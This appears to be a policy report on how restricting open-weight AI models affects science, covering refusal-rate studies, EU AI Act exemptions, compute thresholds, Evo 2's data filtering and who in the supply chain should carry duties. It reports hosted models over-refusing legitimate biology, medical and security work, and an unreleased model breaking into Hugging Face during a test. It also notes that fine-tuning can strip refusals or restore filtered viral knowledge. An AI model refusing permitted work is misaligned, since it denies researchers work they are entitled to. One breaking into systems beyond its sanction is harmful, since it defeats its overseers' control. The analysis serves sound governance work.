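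This loss comes from relying on closed models. Restricting open models would add to it only where researchers lost an open model that could have replaced the closed one. Providers' control over hosted models makes those models safer, as when OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update, but it also lets providers retire models that scientists still need. A government can interrupt research too, as one did when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5.

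Published weights solve the problem only if somebody keeps the files and records how they ran them. Researchers are careless about this too. Dong and colleagues found that 19 per cent of mentions of open-weight models omitted the model's size.

### Adapting a model to a field or language

Scientists customise open models much more often than closed ones. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than half a million papers that cited foundation models released by 2024. Scientists customised the open models they used 40 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for closed models. Part of the gap may reflect the kinds of models that are open, many of which analyse images.

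A hosted fine-tuning API could have handled the training on medical consultations for the medical version of Llama in *SafeTune*. But the researchers then repaired the model's refusals by adjusting its weights directly, which they could not have done through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also help researchers in poorer regions and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and so far open-weight models have made up a larger share of language research in richer countries. Dong and colleagues found that where this share was ten percentage points higher, income per person was 20 to 33 per cent higher. Rich countries can more easily afford the computers to run these models, so publishing the weights alone may do little for poor countries.

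### Data that must stay on site

Hospitals and laboratories that must keep patient records or unpublished results in-house are in much the same position as Hugging Face, which used a local model to investigate the July break-in.

Much medical research avoids the difficulty of sending patient data to a model provider by using shared test material. For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues sent 1,122 rare-disease cases from an existing benchmark to models hosted by Anthropic and OpenAI. A hospital that wanted to repeat the test on its own patients might need their consent, a contract with the provider, or its own copy of a model. Running its own copy helps only if the hospital can afford the hardware and the open model is good enough. Tse and colleagues list local processing of sensitive data among the benefits of open weights,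 but do not estimate how much research depends on it.

### Legitimate questions that hosted models refuse

Researchers have measured refusals in biology more thoroughly than any other loss to science from restrictions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 questions that any model should answer. Some were about ordinary biology, and others asked for harmless information about risky subjects. Most models, open and closed, answered more than 98 per cent. The two strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76 and 79 per cent.

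Every open-weight model answered at least 95 per cent of the harmless questions. But none refused even half of the 398 questions that the researchers thought models should refuse from the general public. This permissiveness helps biologists, but it also helps people who intend harm.

Some newer models are much stricter. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 per cent of the harmless questions on 29 October. A week later it answered 56.7 per cent, while still refusing about 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had evidently found a way to block less legitimate work without letting many more dangerous questions through. The change also meant a biologist who tested the model in October could not count on the same result in November.

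Refusals can be more disruptive in long tasks, because one blocked step can stop the whole analysis. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 tasks adapted from published biology. One, based on antivenom research, asks for small proteins that bind a cobra toxin. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a closed model and the software that runs it as an agent, and refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent. The refusals usually came from filters that stopped the request before the model could consider it. With GPT-5.5, the filter refused 40 per cent of the tasks and the model 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues do not count every refusal as a mistake, because some tasks could also have harmful uses. They tested no open-weight models, so their figures don't show how much a biologist would gain by switching to one.

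Refusal rates were highest in medicine. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 17.4 per cent of the questions in a standard set of medical exam questions and all but seven of the 1,122 rare-disease cases. It answered 96.6 per cent of the remaining exam questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, refused none of the rare-disease cases, so a researcher could have used it instead, with somewhat lower accuracy elsewhere. These tests date from the summer, and SecureBio reports that Anthropic has kept reducing false alarms since then.

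When one model refuses a question, a researcher can sometimes get an answer from an open-weight model without downloading it. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes asking several models about a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded the best open answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's at 75, though this was one question and one grader. The researcher reached the open models through OpenRouter, a hosted service. Publishing weights can therefore help scientists who never handle the files, because other companies can offer the model without its developer's filters.

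In computer security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending networks in a supervised competition. The three models tested refused 12.2 per cent of all requests and 43.8 per cent of those asking for help making systems harder to attack. They refused more often when students said they were authorised to do the work, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. All three models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but hosted models blocked requests during the Hugging Face investigation, which suggests the problem persists.

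The biology studies counted refused requests, so their figures don't show whether a refusal delayed someone by a minute or ended a line of research. Providers also cannot always tell which research is legitimate. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked accounts belonging to working scientists, including one studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company acknowledged that it could not be certain whether the scientists intended harm.

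### How much science runs on closed services

Much everyday research does not need access to model weights. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million Gemini conversations, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the inventory at 2,690 models and the survey at 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the researchers used AI every day, and on average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. They used much of that time for more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

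None of the study's four main findings distinguishes open from closed models. Its evidence on general-purpose language models comes largely from Gemini, which is closed, so it cannot show how much scientists use open ones. Scientists used general-purpose models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and a hosted service is often enough for these tasks. They used specialised models for predictions in their own fields.

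AI companies' studies show heavy use of closed services, but not what share of all scientific work those services account for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions.

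Dong and colleagues found that, since 2023, 47.8 per cent of language-technology papers have used a closed model from the three main providers and 53.6 per cent have used an open-weight model, with many using both. Across all of science, Trišović and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the models scientists adopted were open, but their data end in 2024, and use of closed models was growing much faster.

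Most of these open models are small. In 2024 nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, according to Trišović and colleagues. In the language-technology papers, the median open-weight model had 8 billion. Even if a developer trained a model of that size on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the computation would be

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

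That is about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a sixtieth of California's. Rules limited to frontier models would not affect most current scientific use of open weights.

Restrictions could still hold science back later. Published papers reflect choices researchers made months or years earlier, and scientists may use small models because they cannot afford larger ones. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models tended to appear in more prominent journals and attract more citations. But better-funded teams may be able to afford both larger models and better research, so this does not show that the larger models caused the success.

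### What the weights leave out

Open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on a finished model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the model's training also takes the data and training code. A scientist who wants to know whether a model worked out a fact or copied it from a document needs to search the training data. For such questions, a smaller model like those in *K2-Horizon*, released with its data and intermediate versions, can be more useful than a frontier model released as weights alone.

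### Costs without a price

Estimates of what society gains from open-weight models rely heavily on comparisons with things like open science and open-source software. *Beyond the Binary* cites a European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that linked open-source software to about 2.2 per cent of national income in the long run. Neither study measured open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that direct evidence is limited.

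The cost of compliance for small developers is also uncertain. No American or European law requires a safety test, so nobody can have measured what a mandatory one costs in practice. Small developers could already record the staff time and legal fees they spend on the EU's documentation and copyright duties. A useful estimate would separate those expenses from the cost of testing a model after hostile fine-tuning, which would probably be much higher and fall mainly on developers of the most capable open models.

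## Legal ways to spare scientific uses

A legislature can keep rules for dangerous models away from scientists in several ways. Thresholds, research exclusions and exemptions for non-commercial models help scientists who build or publish models. Scientists who need somebody else's model depend more on protection for safety testing, on special access, and on reduced versions that a developer can safely publish. Three cases show how differently these devices work:

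- A university laboratory trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, studies its internal workings and posts the weights so that others can check the results.
- A research group publishes a biological sequence model, which learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. The real example here is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025.
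- A hospital fine-tunes an open-weight general model with 8 billion parameters on its own consultations, first for a study and later for use with patients.

### Compute and capability thresholds

The laboratory's training run uses

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

That is about 1/120 of 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and just under 10²³, the Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model. The draft figure was 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and would have covered the laboratory's model. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that several of the small models used to set the draft figure came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The Commission decided that such models were not representative of those the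 Act should cover. However, the laboratory would exceed 10²³ if it trained on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

For Evo 2, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* that the largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Each letter is a token, so the sum is

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

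The formula is rougher here, because Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard language model.

Suppose the original developer trained the general model on 33 trillion tokens, and the hospital fine-tunes it with three passes over 8,000 consultations of 1,000 tokens each. The fine-tuning adds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the total training compute.

| Model | Operations | Share of EU line (10²⁵) | Share of California's line (10²⁶) |
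| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory's model | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 2.2% |
| Hospital's model, including original training | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 1.6% |

The hospital does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model either. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The hospital would have to do about 460,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach that threshold.

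All three models therefore fall outside the rules for the most powerful models. That seems right for laboratory and hospital use, but Evo 2's developers worried that a model like it could help someone design viruses that infect people. A threshold high enough to spare academic work can also exempt a specialised model with dangerous uses.

In the EU, lowering the threshold would not solve this. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model also depends on whether it generates language, or images or video from text. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only model weather or physical systems. None of the guidelines' examples is a DNA model, but the same reasoning probably applies. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to converse and reason about the world, and Evo 2 cannot do this with the strings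 of letters it writes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* notes that the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but that power covers only general-purpose models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a separate threshold for biology, requiring reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. Training the largest Evo 2 took about 22 times that many operations. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, falls almost exactly at the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* records that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Evo 2 appeared a month later. A threshold that low would also cover models of crops and soil bacteria, so exceeding it is a better reason to run a short test than to block publication.

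A capability threshold could in principle distinguish the crop model from the dangerous one. But the usual tests consist of English questions or hacking tasks, which don't work on a DNA model. Regulators would need other tests, such as whether a model can predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity. The laboratory's small model would need little more than a quick check. The hospital could mostly rely on the original developer's results, since training on medical consultations doesn't teach a model how to make weapons, but it would still have to check that the model refuses dangerous requests after that training.

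### The EU's research exclusions

Two clauses of the AI Act directly protect research. Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose ...". Article 2(8), quoted in an analysis by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

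Article 2(6) exempts models based on their purpose and could protect a model for its whole life, while Article 2(8) covers work only until release but also applies to commercial products. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a company that starts using an AI system internally may already have put it into service, because the Act's definition includes supply for one's own use. Article 2(8) would cover work before that point. Afterward, the system would stay outside the Act only if its sole purpose were scientific research. Pistillo presents this as the most plausible reading of a question that is still open.

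#### When publishing a model ends the exclusion

Article 2(8) fairly clearly stops protecting a company's general-purpose model once the company places it on the market. That happens when the company first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission gives the first upload to a public repository as an example, and treats the developer, rather than the repository, as the provider.

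Whether the AI Act's research exemption covers a university that publishes a model is disputed. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the exemption, Article 2(6), covers only putting a model into service, so it would protect use inside the laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but perhaps not a public upload. They add that uploading may not count as research, since a scientist can complete an investigation without it. Leading conferences nevertheless encourage authors to publish their models and code.

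The best reply is that a university posting a model is not engaged in commerce. Under the EU's general guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on the circumstances, including how regularly someone supplies the goods, who they are and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding are not persuaded. They point out that non-profits can also act commercially, and they read the Act as covering professional activity in general.

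If the reply is right, the Act probably would not cover a university that makes a single upload alongside a paper, but it probably would cover one that regularly releases models with a corporate partner. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. Stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both clauses, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reposts a Commission text.

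The laboratory can largely ignore this dispute because its model is too small to count as general-purpose, and Evo 2's developers can probably ignore it too. The dispute matters to a university that publishes a much larger model, such as the biggest K2-Horizon model. Even then, an open licence would exempt the university from the documentation duties if the model posed no systemic risk.

These clauses help the hospital least. Its fine-tuned version might qualify while it is used only for a study, but not once doctors use it to treat patients. A general chatbot is also still covered by the Act when a scientist uses it. Under Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer website reproduces, other AI systems that may be used for research remain subject to the law.

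The Act provides a supervised route between the study and ordinary care by letting developers test high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. An authority must approve the plan, though the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, and participants must give informed consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the Digital Omnibus in July, extends such trials to AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices. Medical device law still applies. The AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

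#### Research inside companies

Neither clause is limited to universities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European drug industry's federation argues that AI used solely to develop medicines is exempt. This is a reasonable reading of the text, and it is harmless for most drug research.

A research exemption is harder to justify for AI developers. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and an unreleased research model carried out most of it. A law that exempted all research and testing before release would not cover accidents like this one. The EU's rules partly close this gap by requiring a provider to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development, if the model eventually goes on the market. The gap remains for a model that never leaves the company. On Pistillo's reading, using such a model for ordinary business could bring it under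 the Act, but a company that used it only for AI research could argue that the Act does not apply.

A narrower exclusion would avoid this. The law could exempt research from documentation and market-approval duties while still requiring anyone who runs a highly capable agent to contain it and report accidents. This would not burden the laboratory, because its model cannot break into anything.

Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers may publish their models. They suggest labelling these models "pre-compliance research publications" and preventing companies from using the same route to escape their duties. This is a sensible fix for the laboratory, but it would be a mistake for a dangerous sequence model because a label does not limit what a downloader can do. Any right to publish would need an exception for the few models that fail a test for dangerous abilities.

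### Exemptions for non-commercial models

The EU's open-source exemption depends on how openly a model is released, and an academic purpose doesn't help a model qualify. A model is disqualified if its licence allows only research use, or if it is free for academics but businesses must pay. The exemption therefore differs from one for all models that nobody sells, which seems a natural approach.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to reduce their legal risk by sharing a model only for research and making each downloader agree to that restriction. A university that follows this advice strengthens its claim to be outside the Act, but if the claim fails, the university has also lost the open-source exemption.

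Research-only terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Weak enforcement hardly matters for the laboratory's model, but it matters a great deal for Evo 2, because the danger comes from whoever downloads the model, and the developers' lack of a profit motive doesn't reduce that danger.

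The Commission allows some precautions within an open licence. A developer may verify users' identities, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. But the licence must still let recipients pass the model on, so the developer's identity checks do not cover people who get the model from someone else.

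The exemption does little for the hospital because the hospital does not publish its model. If it published the model, it would need an open licence like anyone else, and would have to make sure that the weights revealed nothing about its patients.

### Protection for good-faith safety testing

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems have to provoke it, which can break a provider's terms of use or even the law. The EU's July 2026 amendments ban AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A recital in the amending regulation allows for testing whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, but only where national law recognises a defence for such work, so the same test could be a crime in some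 member states and lawful in others.

A broader protection would stop prosecutors and AI companies from punishing testers who act in good faith, limit the harm and report what they find. If the laboratory also probed hosted models, a provider could no longer close its account for asking dangerous questions, but the protection would not give the laboratory any model weights.

The biology group's case is harder. To find out whether someone could restore the dangerous knowledge the group left out, a tester has to try restoring it, and a successful test creates the model the group wanted to avoid. The protection should cover the experiment and the written findings, but not publishing the resulting weights. The hospital could use the protection to test its model with harmful requests before patients arrive, but not for routine treatment, which is not a safety test.

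### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data. Before training, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to keep an open model from helping anyone design or alter viruses that cause disease in people. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, which biologists study as possible treatments for infections.

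The removal worked in the sense that Evo 2 predicts the missing kinds of genome poorly. On human viruses, it does little better than chance at judging how mutations affect a protein. This weakness also makes the model of little use to a team that wants to forecast the next variant of a virus or choose a vaccine target. The developers removed plant viruses too, so scientists who study crop diseases also get little from it.

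In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how durable the protection is by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The fine-tuned model became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also showed some ability to pick out mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequences from that virus. Given one escape mutation and one ordinary one, it would rank them correctly about six times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

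This ability is weak and far from what designing a working virus would require, but it took only fine-tuning, and a better-funded team might go further. Leaving data out protects a model best when the data are hard to get elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues expected anyone attacking their filtered language models to struggle to find good training material, but an attacker on Evo 2 can find it easily because public databases hold the genomes of many human viruses.

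The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested on language models could reduce the burden on virologists if approved users got the complete version. But nobody has shown that this works for a DNA model, and anyone could still fine-tune the published part on public genomes.

Reduced models suit the other two cases better. The laboratory can study most questions about a model's internal workings using a model that lacks knowledge of pandemic viruses, but not the question of how models store dangerous knowledge. The hospital can probably use such a model too, although its infectious disease specialists might notice the missing knowledge.

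### Controlled access to biological models

If public data can undo the safeguard, one answer is to control the most dangerous data. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 article in the journal Science, proposes grading biological data by risk, modeled on the safety levels laboratories use for handling germs. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval for a small share, such as measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. This would not restrict genomes that are already public, but a genome alone does not show which mutations make a virus more dangerous. Finding that out takes experiments, many of which have not been done yet.

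Controls can also apply to the model. A group could host a sequence model, verify users' identities and screen their requests. Or it could let approved scientists run their own code on the weights inside a secure computing facility. *Beyond the Binary* supports this kind of arrangement in general terms, favoring wide sharing unless the risks call for restricted access.

Biologists have good reasons to be wary. Somebody has to decide who is a legitimate scientist, and Anthropic could not be certain who was when it blocked researchers' accounts. Approval is likely to favour well-known institutions in rich countries over a small laboratory near an outbreak. Reviewers without access cannot repeat the experiment. Wernick and Meding's complaint about the AI Act, that ordinary researchers lack the time, money and expertise for heavy compliance work, applies here too. Charging users to cover the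 cost would create another problem in Europe, where a model available only through its developer's paid service loses the open-source exemption because the Commission counts it as monetised.

Some of these objections are about how the scheme is run, and a public body could address them by setting deadlines for decisions, publishing its reasons, hearing appeals and paying for the computers. The loss of independent checking is harder to repair, though reviewers could get temporary access to the same facility. Restricting access seems justified despite these drawbacks for a model that can identify which mutations make a human virus spread. The case for restricting Evo 2 as published is much weaker, because it can do this only weakly and only after fine-tuning.

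Controlled access would suit the laboratory only if it could examine the model's weights. A secure facility could allow that for frontier models whose developers will not publish the weights. The hospital needs a copy on its own machines, so the developer would have to approve the hospital once and then trust it to guard the weights.

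## Which actors in the supply chain should carry the duties

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines takes over several jobs that the developer of a closed model does for its customers, such as monitoring for misuse and installing fixes. Many proposals on frontier AI cover only developers, so they could not assign these duties to the hospital. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to regulate the model, its developer or its uses, and then how to divide these duties among everyone who handles a published model.

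### Models, companies and uses

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares these approaches and mostly favours regulating the company.

A model-based law applies to any model with a certain property, usually its training compute, but that property goes out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Lawmakers have to settle questions such as whether it includes generating artificial training data or repeating part of a run that failed. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid the need to measure compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. That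 objection is much weaker if the law requires developers to test a model before anyone knows whether it has them.

Use-based laws regulate what people do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to produce risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. On a literal reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. A worse problem for frontier models is that some dangers arise during training, when users can neither see nor address them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no customer whose use a law could have regulated.

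A company-based law would regulate any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators could then look at everything the developer does, including how it guards its secrets and uses models internally, and nobody would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts already have ways to deal with that in banking and labour law.

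The strongest objection is that a company below the regulatory threshold can produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people build weapons, and that they have no very good answer for that case. Open-weight models have become good at hacking since they wrote in July 2025, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

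Their own comparison of banks with drug companies suggests that company-based regulation fits closed models better than open ones. Regulators supervise banks because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They approve individual medicines because a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through its maker's later actions. A hosted model is like the bank's product, while published weights are more like the medicine, except that anyone can modify them. Supervising the developer still matters while it trains and tests an open-weight model, but after publication a law has to cover the people who modify and run it.

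### What each actor can know and prevent

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists 15 safety measures and names who should take the lead on each. It was written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and draws on a workshop held with the software host GitHub. Developers lead or share the lead on 12 measures, companies that build applications on six, and hosting services on five. Modifiers lead on only one, safety measures tailored to a particular use, but have a supporting role in seven more. Cloud companies and final users lead on none.

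The workshop's participants agreed on this list, but nobody has measured whether its division of duties works best. It also seems to assign too few duties to modifiers, who know exactly what they changed. Srikumar and colleagues expect that modifiers may need closer attention as their part of the industry matures. The table extends their approach to the whole chain.

| Actor | What it can know | What it can prevent | Duty that fits |
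| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider | Who rents computing power, and how much | Further use of its machines by an abuser | Verify large customers; act on credible reports |
| Original developer | Training data, test results, known flaws | Publication of dangerous abilities | Test before release, including after hostile fine-tuning; document and warn |
| Modifier | What it changed, and with what data | Careless or harmful changes | Test the new version; disclose the original model and the changes |
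| Hosting platform | Who uploaded a model, and its declared ancestry | Easy discovery and download | Handle reports, remove illegal models, pass on warnings |
| Service provider running the weights | Accounts and requests | Abuse through its own service | Filter, suspend abusers, keep records |
| Deployer | The setting and the people affected | Use in an unsuitable setting or without checks | Test locally, supervise, install corrections |
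| User | Their own purpose | Their own misuse | Obey the law; report faults |

Imposing duties on cloud companies is appealing because the largest models need hardware that few people own. These companies can check who their large customers are and respond when somebody reports a crime, but they are badly placed to judge whether a customer's model is safe. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy cannot easily distinguish a hospital fine-tuning a model on medical records from someone training away the model's refusals.

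One company can also fill several of these roles. Hugging Face stores model files for download and runs some models for users, but it can monitor only the models it runs. Srikumar and colleagues observe that a platform running a model has much the same powers as a company with its own application. Any company that runs a model should therefore have a duty to monitor it, whatever the company calls itself.

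Several actors in the supply chain can help prevent sexual images made without consent. Developers can screen the training data, and both they and those who modify the model can add filters. Hosting platforms can remove models built for this purpose, and application companies can detect abuse and let victims report it. Social media companies can limit the spread of images that get through. None of them can do all of this, but a law needs to name who must perform each duty, because if everyone is told to share the responsibility, each may assume that somebody else has acted.

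### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so the hospital would not count as a provider.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is

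(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵ operations

Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and a company fine-tunes all of them on 1 billion tokens. The company uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/24,000 of the amount that would make the company a provider. The company would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, which is closer to training a frontier model than to adapting one.

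If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. In the example, the cutoff for a modifier without the original figure would be only a third of the cutoff for one who knew it, so developers can help modifiers by publishing the number.

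A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its change, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

The rule still appears current. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction, and the Commission's publication page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025. A legal update from Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission says it may change its approach as technology develops. Enforcement has begun, with the EU's AI Office sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers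 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

#### Effort is not danger

The rule protects small firms from requirements written for large developers. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that businesses making small changes should not be unduly burdened. The Commission also expects few modifiers to meet the threshold at present.

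But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a small set of examples and a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Under the one-third compute threshold, that person is not a provider, while a company that spends months teaching a model Finnish might become one.

The Commission partly answers this by explaining that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should allow for smaller modifications in its own assessment. That makes sense for the removal of refusals, since every developer knows that people will try it, but less sense for the addition of rare data on dangerous viruses. The Commission could in principle treat someone who adds such data as a provider, because the compute figure only indicates whether a change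 is significant. However, its FAQ describes the rule more rigidly, as applying "specifically" when a change takes more than a third of the original compute.

A modest additional rule would close much of the gap by requiring anyone who publishes a version with its safeguards deliberately removed, or with new abilities in a dangerous field, to disclose the change and test the result, however little compute the change took. The rule would add no duties for the hospital in the earlier example beyond the local testing it should do anyway.

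### The dispute over SB 1047

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment also required that this compute cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to meet these duties led to such a harm.

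Much of the argument was about modified versions made by people other than the original developer. The final text of SB 1047 passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model right at the 10²⁶ threshold, the EU's later one-third rule sets almost the same compute requirement. Below these thresholds, the EU does not place a provider's duties on the modifier, whereas SB 1047 treated the new version as a derivative of the original and extended the original developer's duty of care to it.

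Opponents argued that no company publishing weights could answer for what strangers did with them. They also objected to requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, since developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control but kept the duty of care for derivatives. Supporters replied that the duty required reasonable care, not a guarantee against misuse. A developer that had tested its model against foreseeable changes and taken sensible precautions would have had a defence even if someone later misused a modified version.

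Both sides had a point, because the burden depended on what courts would have accepted as reasonable care. An open-weight developer could have complied if that meant testing after hostile fine-tuning, but nobody could have complied if it meant making the safeguards impossible to remove, since no known method does that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The veto therefore did not settle who should be responsible for modified models. SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains no comparable duty of care.

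### Use restrictions that disappear

Developers can also try to pass duties down the chain by contract. Some publish weights under licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or weapons development, and expect anyone who modifies the model to include the same restrictions in their own licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 leading open models had permissive open-source licences. Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences with acceptable-use terms, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4 per cent of the total, came with a separate use policy.

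Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how far ethical-use restrictions pass from models to those derived from them. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives, such as fine-tunes, mergers of several models and compressed copies. They used a program to search licence texts for ethical restrictions. On 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, 96 per cent of those the program flagged had restrictions, and it flagged 91 per cent of all those that did.

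The researchers started with 1,916 original models that carried restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through as many as ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 generations. As a formula, the share after *h* generations is roughly

(1/2)^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59 per cent after one generation, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three.

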